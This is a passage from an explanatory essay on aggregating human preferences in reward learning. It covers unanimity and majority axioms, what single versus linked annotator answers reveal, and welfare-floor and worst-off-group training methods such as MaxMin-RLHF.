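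An explicit limit on the parameters has the same effect, even with one annotator. Suppose an annotator gives two features weights of 0.5 and 1, and ranks responses with features (1, 0), (0, 0) and (−0.1, 0.1). These weights make the third response slightly better than the second. If θ must have length 1, the best Bradley–Terry fit is roughly (1, 0.05), which puts the third response below the second. This fit gets that comparison wrong because it better matches the annotator's two comparisons with the first response, where the differences are larger.

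### Rules built to respect unanimity

Penalising the model only when it disagrees with the majority on a pair would fix the example with the jokes. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* shows that this change restores pairwise majority consistency for almost any loss that never decreases. But it doesn't guarantee that the model will follow unanimous preferences, and neither does any other linear rule that uses only the direction of each majority. Sometimes no θ can reproduce all the majority preferences, so the rule has to reverse at least one. If it can't distinguish a 51 percent majority from a unanimous one, it may reverse the unanimous one. The same can happen when developers replace votes with majority labels.

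The paper's solution, leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality, builds a ranking from the top down. For each position, it picks the response that beats the most others by majority vote, among those that some θ could place there without reversing a unanimous preference. This rule satisfies both axioms. It also puts a response first if a majority ranks it first, and keeps the winner first if an annotator moves it up.

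Like the ordinary Copeland rule, the rule can give two groups of annotators the same ranking when they vote separately but a different one when they vote together. The linear version of Kemeny's rule, which picks the available ranking with the fewest disagreements with annotators, avoids this problem but can violate unanimity. If a developer forces it to respect unanimity, the problem returns. In ordinary voting, Kemeny's rule respects unanimity and also preserves a shared ranking when groups merge, so the conflict comes from the restriction on which rankings the model can produce.

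### Richer models and better data

Real reward models are rarely linear, but more flexible models can fail too. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that polynomial rewards of any fixed degree can violate both axioms under Bradley–Terry and similar losses. The construction needs only two features and three annotators, each of whom cares about just one of the features. The number of responses it uses grows with the degree, from 8 for degree 2 to 112 for degree 10. They prove a similar failure of unanimity for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, given a suitable bound on the parameters. They conjecture that this failure extends to transformers, the type of network behind language models.

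These proofs fix the model first and then construct data on which it overrules unanimous annotators. In practice, a developer already has a dataset and can choose a larger model. If that model can set each response's score independently, and every annotator has compared every pair, the Borda result applies and unanimity holds again. But this guarantee covers only the responses in the dataset, and a reward model is meant to score new ones.

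Hollender and Kraiczy prove a positive result for linear rewards, assuming that the differences between compared responses all have the same length and point in every direction equally often. The fitted θ then respects every preference on which all the annotators would agree, even about pairs of responses they never saw. The theorem also requires at least two annotators whose parameter vectors point in different directions, and a convex loss that is bounded below, never decreases and is rising at zero.

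The proof uses the fact that, with such balanced data, an annotator's loss falls whenever θ turns towards that annotator's vector. If θ got a unanimous preference wrong, a small turn in the unanimously preferred direction would bring it closer to every annotator's vector. Everyone's loss would fall, so θ couldn't have been the best fit.

A developer can easily make the differences equal in length by rescaling each one before computing the loss. In the example, this would turn "two more examples" into "one more example". Jokes and examples would then get equal weight from the disputed prompts, so the unanimous prompt would decide which counts for more, and the model would agree with the annotators. Covering every direction is much harder when there are hundreds of features. Hollender and Kraiczy suggest reweighting comparisons or collecting more, but they don't yet have bounds on how much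 data this would take.

Even perfectly balanced data don't guarantee pairwise majority consistency. Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that this is a flaw. If 51 percent of annotators share one parameter vector and 49 percent share another, consistency requires the model to adopt the first vector completely, and to switch to the second if a few people change their minds. A developer might prefer a model somewhere between the two.

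*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives another reason not to expect too much from richer features. It splits a reward model's avoidable loss into a part caused by features too coarse to tell responses apart and a part caused by majority cycles, which no set of scores can reproduce. As the features get richer, the paper's lower bound on the first part falls, but its lower bound on the second rises because finer distinctions expose more cycles. In the paper's experiments, the total was often lowest at an intermediate number of features.

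This result is weaker evidence about unanimity than it may seem. Unanimous preferences can't form a cycle if each annotator is consistent, so richer features don't create conflicts among these preferences. If the richer features preserve every distinction the coarser ones made, the model can still produce any scores it could before, so an ideal fit would never get worse overall. The rise in the experiments presumably comes from imperfect fitting in practice.

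### An algorithm with fewer violations

Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy tried to enforce the axioms directly in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (October 2026). Their method adds a separate correction, called slack, to each response's linear score and looks for the smallest total slack that puts every unanimous pair and every majority pair in the right order by a fixed margin. If the majority preferences form cycles, the method first drops enough of them to break the cycles, but never drops a unanimous one. Minimising the slack is a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently. Unlike the Copeland-based rule, it has a solution even if no θ respects every unanimous preference.

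The corrections don't help with new responses, so a developer can deploy only the linear part, which may still violate the axioms. A second version of the program therefore also penalises the linear part for every pair where it falls short of the margin.

Nasipuri and colleagues tested both versions on data from the Habermas Machine, a project on AI-assisted deliberation in which each person in a group of five ranked four statements written by a language model. Each trial used 500 questions and 768 features. The table shows how often the linear part alone reversed a preference.

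| Method | Unanimous pairs reversed | Other majority pairs reversed | All pairs reversed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Bradley–Terry | 2.24% | 22.71% | 17.51% | 2,979 s |
| Smallest slack | 0.65% | 1.91% | 1.59% | 309 s |
| Slack plus penalty | 0.44% | 1.72% | 1.39% | 722 s |

The percentages imply that about a quarter of the pairs were unanimous. In a trial of roughly 3,000 pairs, Bradley–Terry reversed about 17 of the roughly 760 unanimous preferences, and the best method reversed about 3. Among majority preferences that were not unanimous, Bradley–Terry reversed around 500 and the best method around 40.

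The comparison favours the new method because it counts violations on the same pairs used to fit the models. With 768 parameters, a program designed to reduce reversals can partly memorise those pairs. Bradley–Terry is also designed to predict how often people choose each response, rather than to reduce reversals. The experiment shows that unanimity failures happen with real preferences and that a better θ often exists. Researchers would have to test the new method on questions left out of the fitting to learn whether it also ranks unseen responses better.

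### How often it matters

Unanimity gets rarer as the number of annotators grows. If each annotator independently has a 90 percent chance of preferring the better response, five will all prefer it 59 percent of the time, but fifty only 0.5 percent of the time. Halpern and colleagues accept that unanimity is unlikely in practice. They still think a reward model's failure to respect it is worth studying, because a method that ignores the strongest possible consensus fails a standard that every common voting rule meets.

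The model can also overrule near-unanimous preferences. In the example, a prompt on which 95 percent of annotators agreed would influence the parameters less than the unanimous one did, so the model would reverse that preference too. Near-unanimous preferences are probably much more common than unanimous ones. They are also hard to detect if a dataset has only one label per comparison, since the developer can't tell a choice everyone would make from one that divides people evenly.

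Agreement is more likely when the "voters" are principles. Hollender and Kraiczy consider a constitution that requires a model to be helpful, honest and harmless, where each principle favours one of two responses. With only three principles, one response will often be better on all of them. A reward model that scored it lower would favour an answer that was less helpful, less honest and more harmful. The theorem applies here if each principle corresponds to a direction in the feature space, which is a simplifying assumption.

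It is unclear how often large reward models overrule unanimous annotators. The 2.24 percent figure comes from a linear model on fixed features, whereas developers often train the features as well. This gives the model more ways to fit a unanimous pair correctly, but no theorem guarantees that it will. A developer with several labels per comparison could count how many unanimous pairs the finished reward model reverses, preferably among comparisons it wasn't trained on.

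The final stage of training can't correct a reversed score, because it has no access to the annotators' choices, and it can magnify the error. In the ideal case, it multiplies each response's original probability by a factor proportional to e^(βr), where r is the response's score and β is larger when the developer lets the model move further from the original. Suppose the joke and the example are the only two options and were equally likely at first. With the fitted gap of 0.06, the response that everyone prefers appears about 35 percent of the time when β is 10, and 4 percent of the time when β is 50. If the original model strongly favored the better response, that would offset some of the damage, but the offset shrinks as the developer lets training move the model further.

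## What a non-separable rule needs to know

A better-fitted reward model would contradict unanimous annotators less often, but it would still lack information that inequality-averse rules need. Developers typically discard annotators' identities and treat each choice as a separate record, so Ge and colleagues estimate that each person provides about one bit of information. Developers can use these records to work out how often each response wins, but not whether the people behind a close result care a great deal or hardly at all.

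### Split or indifferent

In an example from Halpern and colleagues, response A gives everyone a utility of 2, while response B gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The plain sum is the same for both responses, but the Nash product is higher for A, since 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1. If people always pick the response they prefer, each response gets half the picks. Now suppose that B also gives everyone 2, and that people choose by tossing a coin. Each response again gets half the picks, but the Nash product is now the same for both. A developer who has only one choice per person can't tell these two populations apart.

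The Nash product has this problem too, even though it is separable. Separability allows a developer to ignore people like Person 3, who fare the same either way. But under any rule that gives more weight to the worse off, the developer still needs to know how well off the *affected* people are. The sum of square roots and the rank-weighted sum would also favour A in the first population and be indifferent in the second.

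### What one answer per person reveals

Ge and colleagues work out how much a developer can learn from very few questions per person. They use the linear model from the last section, with d features for each response and a separate list of weights, θ, for each person. They call this list the person's type.

Every type has length 1, meaning its squared weights add up to 1. When people compare two responses, they pick the one with the higher utility, so each answer depends only on the difference q between the two lists of features. The developer draws people at random from a large population and can ask about a difference in any direction.

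Suppose responses have two features, how far they lean to the political right and how formal they are. In one population, half the people have type (1, 0) and half have type (−1, 0), so they disagree about politics and don't care about formality. In another, half have type (0, 1) and half have type (0, −1), so they disagree only about formality. If indifferent people toss a coin, half of each population picks the first response in any pair the developer shows.

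But the two populations need different responses. A response with features (1, 0) gives half of the first population a utility of 1 and the other half −1, while everyone in the second population gets 0. If we score it by the average minus half the standard deviation, it gets −0.5 in the first population and 0 in the second. A response with features (0, 1) gets the opposite scores. The right choice therefore depends on which population the developer is serving, and the developer can't tell that from the pick rates because they are identical.

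Two people with opposite types always give opposite answers, so replacing one such pair with another doesn't change any pick rate. The proof implies that single answers show how many *more* people have a given type than its exact opposite, but not how many people have either.

That is enough to find the average type, because opposite types cancel out. The average type gives the average utility of any response, so a developer can maximise the plain sum. The developer asks each person about a random q of length 1, then records q if the person picks the first response and a list of zeros otherwise. For people of type θ, the recorded q's fill the half of all directions that centres on θ. By symmetry, the average of everything the developer records for that type, including the zeros, is c × θ, where c is the same for all types. The value of c is 1/π with two features and about 0.4/√d when the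 number of features, d, is large. The average over the whole population is then c times the average type, so the developer divides by c to get the average type.

The number of people required grows in proportion to d/ε², where ε is the error the developer will accept. With 768 features, as in the Habermas Machine data from the last section, the developer would need about 240,000 people, each giving one answer, to estimate the average type with a typical error of 0.1.

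### Two answers from the same person

The average type is the first moment of the distribution of types. The second moment consists of the averages of the products θᵢθⱼ, including the squares. The spread of people's utilities depends on the second moment, which single answers don't determine.

A second question solves the problem if the same person answers both. For example, the developer could ask everyone whether they would prefer a response that is further right and more formal, by equal amounts, and then whether they would prefer one that is further right and *less* formal.

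| Population | Yes to the first question | Yes to the second | Same answer to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divided over politics | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Divided over formality | 50% | 50% | 0% |

Someone who cares only about politics ignores formality and so answers both questions the same way, while someone who cares only about formality gives opposite answers. If the developer pools the answers without recording who gave them, the last column disappears and the populations look identical again.

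More generally, to estimate the average of a product, the developer needs evidence about both factors for each person. Answers from different people give only the product of the two averages, which is zero in both populations here. Ge and colleagues extend the single-answer method by multiplying the recorded q's from each person's answers. With k answers per person, this gives the kth moment, which consists of the averages of products of k weights.

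They also prove that two answers per person identify every moment, and therefore the whole distribution. One answer per person is enough to determine the average of any product of an odd number of weights, because such a product changes sign when we replace a type with its opposite. We can split a product of an even number of weights into two products that each have an odd number of weights, and a person's two answers provide the evidence for both.

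This result assumes unlimited data, and the guarantees for finite samples are much weaker. For the third moment, the bound on the number of people grows as d² if each person answers three questions, but as (d + 1)¹¹ if each answers two. With d = 768 features, that is about 590,000 people versus more than 10³¹, before constant factors. These are upper bounds, so a better method might need far fewer people. But a developer who wants to estimate moments beyond the second should plan to ask each person more than two questions.

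The second moment is more manageable, since its bound grows roughly in proportion to d. But halving the guaranteed error in average utility still takes four times as many people. Halving it for the average minus a multiple of the standard deviation takes sixteen times as many, because the square root in the standard deviation magnifies small errors.

The Nash product needs more moments because it depends on the logarithm of each person's utility. No finite set of moments determines the average logarithm exactly, but a few can come close if everyone's utility lies in a known positive range. Suppose the range is 2 to 14, as for Persons 1 and 2 in the running example. The averages of people's utilities and their squares then determine the average logarithm to within 0.11. Adding the average of the cubes reduces the error to 0.04. The average logarithms for x and y differ by 0.20, so three moments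 would be enough to choose y with confidence, but two might not be.

Other aims are far more demanding. A developer might want to offer a set of responses and score it by the average utility that people get from their favourite in the set. The proof that moments are sufficient for this uses about 2d/ε moments when response vectors have length 1, where d is the number of features and ε is the error. For 768 features and an error of 0.1, that is about 15,000 moments, too many to estimate.

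### Strength of preference

Another approach is to ask a single, more informative question. In a graded comparison, a person says whether they *strongly* prefer the first response, meaning that its utility to them exceeds the second's by at least some threshold between 0 and 1. If the responses differ by one unit on politics alone, half of the politically divided population strongly prefers the one further to the right, while nobody in the other population does.

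Ordinary comparisons can't distinguish these cases because everyone has to favour one side. Graded comparisons let people report no strong preference either way, and the number who do shows how much the choice matters to the population. Ge and colleagues prove that one graded answer per person identifies the whole distribution of types for almost every threshold. Any threshold is enough to identify the first two moments.

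However, the developer must now control the exact size of the difference between two responses as well as its direction. Ge and colleagues also give no bound on the number of people, because some thresholds give no information about certain moments and the estimates become unreliable near those thresholds. More fundamentally, everyone has to mean the same thing by "strongly", or someone who uses the word freely would look like someone with intense preferences. A shared threshold therefore compares people's utilities, which many supporters of voting rules hoped to avoid.

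Halpern and colleagues mention two other sources of information. One is people's choice of the best of three responses, which can identify the population almost completely in some models. This fits with the value of linked answers, because each choice shows that one person prefers the chosen response to both of the others. The other source is the time people take to answer, which can indicate how strongly they feel. A developer can record this without asking more questions, but a slow answer could also mean that the responses were long or that the annotator was interrupted.

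### Why the plain sum can still go wrong

Single answers are enough to maximise the plain sum, even though voting rules can lose a lot of average utility in the worst case. In the running example, Person 1 picks y and Person 2 picks x, and the sum favours x by 16 to 13. If Person 2's welfare under x were 8 instead of 14, neither choice would change, but the sum would favour y by 13 to 10.

Halpern and colleagues explain that this problem arises whenever the chance of picking a response isn't a straight-line function of the difference in utility. To see why a straight line would help, suppose that people pick x with a probability of 50 percent plus 5 points for each unit by which they prefer it. Person 1 prefers y by 4 and picks x 30 percent of the time. Person 2 prefers x by 7 and picks it 85 percent of the time. The average is 57.5 percent, and the 7.5 points above 50 correspond to x's correct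 average advantage of 1.5 units. If Person 2's 14 becomes an 8, they prefer x by only 1, and the average falls to 42.5 percent, which correctly favours y.

The Bradley–Terry curve flattens out as the difference in utility between two options grows. If people choose perfectly consistently, the probability of choosing an option jumps from 0 to 100 percent once its utility exceeds the other's. Both patterns understate very strong preferences, so populations with different average utilities can make the same choices. This understatement also causes the distortion described earlier.

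Ge and colleagues prove their positive result for perfectly consistent choices and extend it to Bradley–Terry choices and other known response curves, so the curve doesn't have to be a straight line. The result relies instead on the assumptions that the developer can ask about differences in every direction and that every type has the same length.

These assumptions make it possible to infer the strength of a preference from its direction. Someone who strongly prefers the first of two responses has a type that points in nearly the same direction as the difference between them, and would still pick the first response if the developer tilted that difference by 60 degrees. Someone with a weak preference has a type almost at right angles to the difference and would switch after a small tilt. No one person answers all these questions, but asking a large population random questions covers them.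 Halpern and colleagues' counterexamples involve a single pair of responses and place no common limit on how strongly people can feel, so the data don't reveal strength.

The method relies on the assumption about length to compare different people's utilities. If one person cares ten times as much as another about every feature, both give the same answers when they choose consistently, and the method counts them equally. So it finds the total of people's utilities after scaling everyone's to the same overall strength. The heart transplant method described earlier uses the same scaling, and Harsanyi's theorem gives no reason to prefer this scaling to another.

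Noise doesn't solve this problem either. With Bradley–Terry choices, people who care more would answer more consistently and so count for more, but less than in proportion to how much they care. Noise also makes each answer less informative. With two features and types of length 1, these people would pick their favourite at most 73 percent of the time when q has length 1. The developer would need at least seven times as many people as if everyone always picked their favourite.

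Free choice of questions is also unrealistic for language models. A developer would have to produce, for every possible mixture of hundreds of features, two responses that differ by exactly that mixture, but responses sampled from a model tend to cluster around a few answers. Ge and colleagues treat their positive results as a theoretical upper limit on what developers can achieve. Their negative result is more robust, because if a developer who can ask any question can't learn the spread from single answers, a developer with fewer questions to choose from can't either.

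### The level of a bystander

Person 3 is indifferent between x and y, but linked answers about other responses could also help identify Person 3's type. The type determines c, the utility Person 3 gets from either option, and a rank-weighted sum could then use c.

This works only because the model assigns every person a utility of 0 for a response whose features are all 0. Without that assumption, comparisons can't show whether c is 1 or 101.

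This c is also probably not the number an egalitarian wants. Temkin is concerned with how people's lives go, and most of what makes someone's life go well or badly has nothing to do with an assistant's responses. To account for this, a developer would need information about people's health, income or satisfaction with life.

The developer needs to know both the welfare and the preferences of the same people, so separate surveys of the two wouldn't be enough. If half the population is poor and half prefers a certain policy, the poor might be the ones who prefer it or the ones who don't. This is also why the same person has to answer both questions in the example about politics and formality.

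The information needn't always be precise. Under the rank-weighted sum with weights 3, 2 and 1, the choice changes only at c = 12, so a rough answer would usually be enough. A developer can check how much the answer would change the decision before asking anyone for personal details.

### Priorities about the whole system

A failure of separability across cases can also mislead a developer about even a single person's preferences. Flanigan and Si study people's preferences between decision rules, which specify an output for every possible input. They call a way of ranking whole rules a "priority" and allow each person to have several.

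In their trolley example, someone might have three priorities. *Size* scores a decision rule by how often it spares the larger group. *Family* scores it by how often it spares a group containing a relative. *Proportionality* adds up, over all the protected groups,

−(share of cases in which the rule harms the group − target share)²

A person can apply the first two priorities to one case at a time, but not proportionality.

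Suppose there are two equally common cases. In each, the trolley will hit either one person from group G or two people from group H, and the target share for each group is one half. The table shows the proportionality score of each possible rule.

| | Spare G in case 2 | Spare H in case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Spare G in case 1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Spare H in case 1 | 0 | −0.5 |

Proportionality favours sparing G in case 1 by 0.5 if the system spares H in case 2, and favours sparing H by the same amount if the system spares G in case 2. Someone who sees only case 1 doesn't know which applies. Flanigan and Si assume that people treat every possible background alike, so the two effects cancel out. Size still favours the two people in H, so the person answers "spare H" in both cases.

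Suppose the person gives proportionality a weight of 0.8 and size a weight of 0.2. A rule that always spares H scores 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = −0.2. A rule that spares H in one case and G in the other scores 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. The person's answers support the first rule, but the second scores higher under the person's own weights.

Flanigan and Si prove that this loss is general. If a priority always cancels out completely, then removing it and rescaling the other weights produces the same answers to every comparison, apart from a change in how noisy they are. In the example, the person would answer less consistently than someone who cared only about size. But the developer has no separate measure of how noisy people are, so they can't detect the missing priority from the inconsistency, even with more comparisons of the same kind.

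Egalitarianism can have the same structure. If a system hands out two equally good items, one at a time, to the same two people, an egalitarian wants each to get one. Who should get the first therefore depends on who gets the second. Equal treatment requires consistency between cases that differ only in someone's protected identity. For example, a person might want an assistant to write jokes about two religions or refuse for both. An annotator who sees a request about only one of the religions can't express this preference.

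The cancellation isn't always complete. In larger allocation problems, egalitarian considerations still favor different sides depending on the background, but may favor one side on balance. The answers can then contain some evidence of the priority. A standard method that treats cases as independent may use this evidence incorrectly and learn a worse rule.

The assumption that people treat all backgrounds alike is probably the weakest part of the argument. A real annotator may picture a particular background, such as how police or hospitals treat the two groups today. The answer then reflects both proportionality and the annotator's belief about the background, and the developer doesn't know what that belief is. Ordinary comparisons are therefore still misleading, but in a different way.

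A developer could instead begin the question by describing the background, for example by saying that the system has spared H in case 2. Someone who cares mostly about proportionality would then spare G in case 1. With only 20 such cases there are more than a million possible decision rules, so in practice the developer would have to summarise the background, perhaps by giving each group's current share of the harm.

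Flanigan and Si propose asking people directly about their priorities. People would describe in writing how they want the system to behave and answer structured questions about it, and the developer would use these priorities to interpret their comparisons. People could also check the resulting model more easily, since it would consist of priorities they had stated.

Turning words into a formula is difficult, however. "Save as many people as possible" could mean that a rule should spare the larger group as often as it can, or that it must always do so. Flanigan and Si note that people may not know which version they mean. A developer could show them cases where the versions differ, but this would help form their priority as well as measure it.

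They also recommend letting people say that they can't decide. Someone might choose at random between hitting an old sandwich and hitting a plastic bag because neither matters, but also between their mother and a thousand strangers because both matter enormously. A forced choice hides this difference, much as pooled choices hide whether a population is indifferent or divided. In Flanigan and Si's simulations, letting people report indecision considerably reduced the number of questions needed to learn their preferences. Those simulations used priorities that apply to one case at a time, so they don't show that reporting indecision would help with proportionality.

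### What to collect, and at what cost

The table lists the data that these rules and priorities call for. The costs are rough judgments, since they depend on the project.

| Data | Purpose | Cost in money | Cost in privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linked answers from each person | To measure how widely utilities vary | Low: annotators can answer several questions in one session | Moderate: a longer record is easier to trace |
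| Strength of preference | To separate weak preferences from strong ones | Low for an extra button, higher for giving "strongly" a common meaning | Low, unless the developer secretly times people |
| A representative sample | To apply the results beyond paid annotators | High: many people don't normally do this work | Moderate: checking the sample takes demographic details |
| A defined reference population | To decide whose welfare counts | Low to define, high to survey if it includes non-users | Depends on who is in it |
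| Welfare outside the system | To find out who is badly off overall | Moderate to high | High: it can include health and income |
| Questions about whole policies | To learn about proportionality and equal treatment | High: they take time to explain and answer | Moderate: people's reasons can reveal religion or politics |

Linking answers may save money, because finding a new participant usually costs more than asking an existing one another question. A developer can link answers without keeping names by giving each person a random number, storing their answers under it, and deleting the contact details. But if a record contains dozens of answers on religion, politics and health, someone who knows the person might still recognise it. Keeping only two or three answers per record would reduce that risk and still be enough to estimate the spread.

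The more priority a rule gives to the worst off, the more sampling matters. If one person in a thousand is very badly served, a random sample of 1,000 people has a 37 percent chance of including no such person. Missing them would barely change the estimated average, but it could completely change the result under maximin. A developer who suspects that a small group does badly could recruit extra people from it and give each of them less weight when estimating the whole distribution, but the developer has to know which groups to look for.

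The reference population matters most for non-separable rules, which also need data about people the choice doesn't affect. If the population is a whole country, existing statistics on income or health could provide a rough distribution for the unaffected people. The developer would still need linked data for the people who gain or lose.

Questions about whole policies are the hardest to ask well. A person can compare two short answers in a minute, but judging two policies means understanding how each behaves over thousands of conversations. A developer could show people a few examples and summaries, such as how often each policy refuses requests from different groups, though whoever writes the summaries decides which patterns people see. These questions also take longer to answer, so the developer can't ask as many people. It may make sense to put them to a small representative group and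 give ordinary comparisons to a larger one. Some people should answer both kinds of question, so that the developer can check whether their stated priorities match their choices.

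## Training on other welfare objectives: results and incentives

Once a developer has collected the right data, they still have to train a model on it through many small adjustments, each based on a small sample of the data. This process suits a sum over people much better than a rule about the worst off.

### Why sums are easier to train on

Suppose a developer repeatedly picks a person at random and adjusts the model slightly to raise that person's utility. On average, these adjustments raise the sum of everyone's utilities, so the developer can consider one person at a time. To raise the sum of the square roots of utilities instead, the developer only has to change the size of each adjustment according to how well off that person already is, without considering anyone else's utility.

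Under a rank-weighted sum, a person's weight depends on how their welfare ranks against everyone else's, so the developer needs welfare estimates for the whole population. The developer also has to keep updating these estimates, because each change to the model can change who is worst off.

Working with small samples doesn't solve this. Suppose three people have utilities of 2, 14 and 20, and at each step the developer draws two at random and helps the worse off. The person at 2 gets help in two of the three pairs, and the person at 14 gets help in the third. Rather than the lowest utility, the developer is maximising a rank-weighted sum, with weights of 2/3 on the lowest utility, 1/3 on the middle one and 0 on the highest. Larger samples come closer to maximin.

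### Training for the worst-off group

Keeping estimates for a few groups is easier than keeping them for every person. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) proposed an early method that uses groups. The developer chooses the number of groups and starts with one reward model for each. Each person joins the group whose reward model best predicts their choices, and the developer then refits each reward model to its members' choices. These two steps repeat until the groups settle. Sorting people this way requires several answers from each person. During the final stage of training, the developer repeatedly checks which group gets the lowest average reward from the current model and adjusts the model to raise that group's reward.

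In a small test with GPT-2, an early language model, 80 percent of the simulated preferences were for positive film reviews and 20 percent were for short ones. Training on a single reward model produced positive reviews that were too long for the minority, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. This was an easy case because the two groups' preferences were compatible.

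A larger test used Tulu2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, and simulated the annotators with GPT-4. When two groups were the same size, a single reward model predicted the second group's choices 70 percent of the time. When the first group was ten times larger, its accuracy for the second group fell to 42 percent, which is worse than guessing. The table shows how often GPT-4, judging by each group's preferences, preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's. The second figure in each cell is for the group that became the minority.

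| Training | First pair of groups | Second pair | Third pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5%, 60.0% | 54.5%, 56.0% | 57.8%, 55.6% |
| Single reward model, equal groups | 56.0%, 52.0% | 53.7%, 54.0% | 55.9%, 52.6% |
| Single reward model, ten to one | 55.1%, 45.1% | 54.0%, 46.0% | 56.0%, 45.0% |

MaxMin-RLHF scores 10 to 15 points higher than the bottom row for the minority, and no lower for the majority. But its groups appear to have been equal in size, so the middle row is the fairer comparison. Against that row, the second group gains only 2 to 8 points, and some of that gain could be due to chance because there were 50 test prompts. The experiment gives stronger evidence that a single reward model neglects minorities than that maximin is the best remedy.

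*SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) calls MaxMin-RLHF the de facto framework for treating diverse preferences fairly, but argues that it has drawbacks. The paper keeps MaxMin-RLHF's objective and proposes a new algorithm based on a representation that the groups share. Sharing makes sense because the worst-off group is often small, so a separate reward model for it would have little training data.

### How the groups change the result

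Any rule about the worst-off group depends on who is in each group. The table applies such a rule to the running example with c = 20, scoring each group by its members' average welfare.

| Groups | Lowest average under x | Lowest average under y | Picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone separate | 2 | 6 | y |
| Person 1; Persons 2 and 3 | 2 | 6 | y |
| Person 2; Persons 1 and 3 | 11 | 7 | x |
| Person 3; Persons 1 and 2 | 8 | 6.5 | x |

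Person 1 is protected only in a group of their own, because a group's average can be high even when one member is badly off. Chakraborty and colleagues group people by their choices, which tends to separate people who want opposite things. A developer who grouped people by country or age instead could easily put Persons 1 and 2 together.

Person 3 is indifferent, so their choices fit both groups equally well, and grouping by choices doesn't determine where they belong. Yet moving Person 3 from Person 2's group to Person 1's changes the result from y to x. The number of groups matters too. If a developer allows for two groups when there are really three, members of the smallest will probably be put in whichever larger group disagrees with them least.

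### Summarising a model by its impact

A developer can also protect individuals directly, without forming groups. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* gives a way to do this when each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features. The main obstacle is that a person's welfare is a curved function of the model's parameters, because the model's chance of picking a response follows the Bradley–Terry curve. The paper avoids the curve by describing a model by its *impact*, a list with one number for each feature:

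impact = average of (p − 1/2) × (features of first response − features of second response)

Here p is the model's probability of picking the first response, and the average is over all the choices the model will face. To get a person's welfare, we multiply each number in the impact by that person's weight on the corresponding feature and add up the results. If the model picked each response with probability 1/2, every person's welfare would be zero.

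For example, suppose half the choices are between two responses that differ only in caution, and half are between two that differ only in brevity, by 4 units in each case. If the model picks the more cautious response with probability p, its impact on caution is 2p − 1, which lies between −1 and 1. The same is true of brevity, so the possible impacts form a square.

The paper proves that the set of possible impacts is always convex, meaning it contains every blend of any two of its members. Each impact inside the set also corresponds to exactly one set of parameters, apart from differences that don't affect the model's choices. A developer can therefore first decide how the model should affect people, then work out the parameters.

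Each person's welfare is linear in the impact, so total welfare is too. A limit on harm to one person is also linear, and a computer can efficiently find the highest total that respects everyone's limits. Suppose Ann and Ben each give caution a weight of 2 and brevity a weight of 1, while Cara gives caution −5 and brevity 1. Every rule in the table always picks the shorter response, since all three people like brevity.

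| Rule | Cautious response picked | Ann and Ben, each | Cara | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total | 0% | −1 | 6 | 4 |
| Highest total with nobody below 0 | 25% | 0 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Maximin | 50% | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Random person decides each choice | 67% | 1.67 | −0.67 | 2.67 |
| Majority vote on each choice | 100% | 3 | −4 | 2 |

The floor at 0 lowers total welfare by half a unit. It has the same effect as giving Ann and Ben a weight of 1.25 each in the sum, which makes their wish for caution exactly balance Cara's dislike of it. The paper proves that, in general, a floor adds weight for people who would otherwise fall below it and for nobody else. To protect the worst off as much as possible, the developer raises the floor to the highest level that everyone can reach at once, which is 1 in the example.

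Adding someone who doesn't care what the model does can change that level. Suppose we add Dan, who cares about neither feature. His welfare is always 0, so the highest floor that everyone can reach falls from 1 to 0. The best total above that floor is then the one in the second row, which makes the model less cautious. If the developer instead fixes the floor at 0 beforehand, adding Dan has no effect. Checking that floor also doesn't require comparing welfare between people, since multiplying all of Cara's weights by 10 wouldn't change whether she is above 0.

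The same method can set a floor for a group's average welfare, although the result depends on how the developer defines the groups. It can also let people lose welfare for the common good. One version allows a person's loss only if average welfare rises enough, and the required rise depends on how public-spirited the developer assumes people are.

### Tests on four kinds of choice

The paper applies the model to four sets of real choices. In the first, people chose which of two patients should get a kidney. In the second, 19 people involved with a food charity chose which organisations should get donations. The third contains responses to trolley problems from a large online experiment called the Moral Machine. In the fourth, 2,387 annotators compared language-model responses.

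The experiments compare the highest total welfare, ordinary RLHF, several floors, and random dictatorship, which lets a randomly chosen person make each choice. The table shows how much total welfare random dictatorship loses compared with the highest total. The majority margin is the average gap between the shares of people on each side of a choice. The last column shows how well each person's estimated weights predicted choices that weren't used to fit them.

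| Choices | Features | Welfare lost by random dictatorship | Majority margin | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney patients | 5 | 15.7% | 0.66 | 87.8% |
| Language-model responses | 15 | 26.0% | 0.60 | 74.5% |
| Food donations | 7 | 31.0% | 0.52 | 79.5% |
| Trolley problems | 20 | 41.8% | 0.41 | 60.1% |

Random dictatorship loses less welfare when people agree more. On the language-model data, some annotators had welfare below zero under each of three methods: maximizing total welfare, RLHF and random dictatorship. Setting minimum welfare levels, or floors, prevented this, but average welfare fell as the floors rose. Most of that loss came from meeting the floors of a small number of people.

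The people choosing between kidney patients in these experiments were not the patients, so their utilities measure how far the system follows their opinions, and "harm" means that it follows someone's opinions less. A floor on these utilities would protect someone with unusual views about who should get a kidney, but it could leave a patient worse off. For medical decisions, it would make more sense to base the floors on the patients' own welfare.

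The estimates for trolley problems are also poor. On the usual measure of prediction error, where lower is better, they score 1.005, while predicting a 50 percent chance every time would score 0.69. The welfare figures for that dataset are therefore weak evidence of what its participants want. Allowing curved utilities clearly improved predictions only for the kidney data, where a system that ignored the curvature would lose only about 1 percent of total welfare.

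### Giving each group its share

Another approach gives each group influence in proportion to its size. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, define a group as everyone who shares the same first choice. They want a rule to follow unanimous preferences and never to make a response less likely because someone ranks it higher. They also propose two new axioms:

- **Proportional alignment.** Each response's probability must be at least some fraction α of the share of people who rank it first. The fraction can depend on the population, and α = 1 is perfect proportionality.
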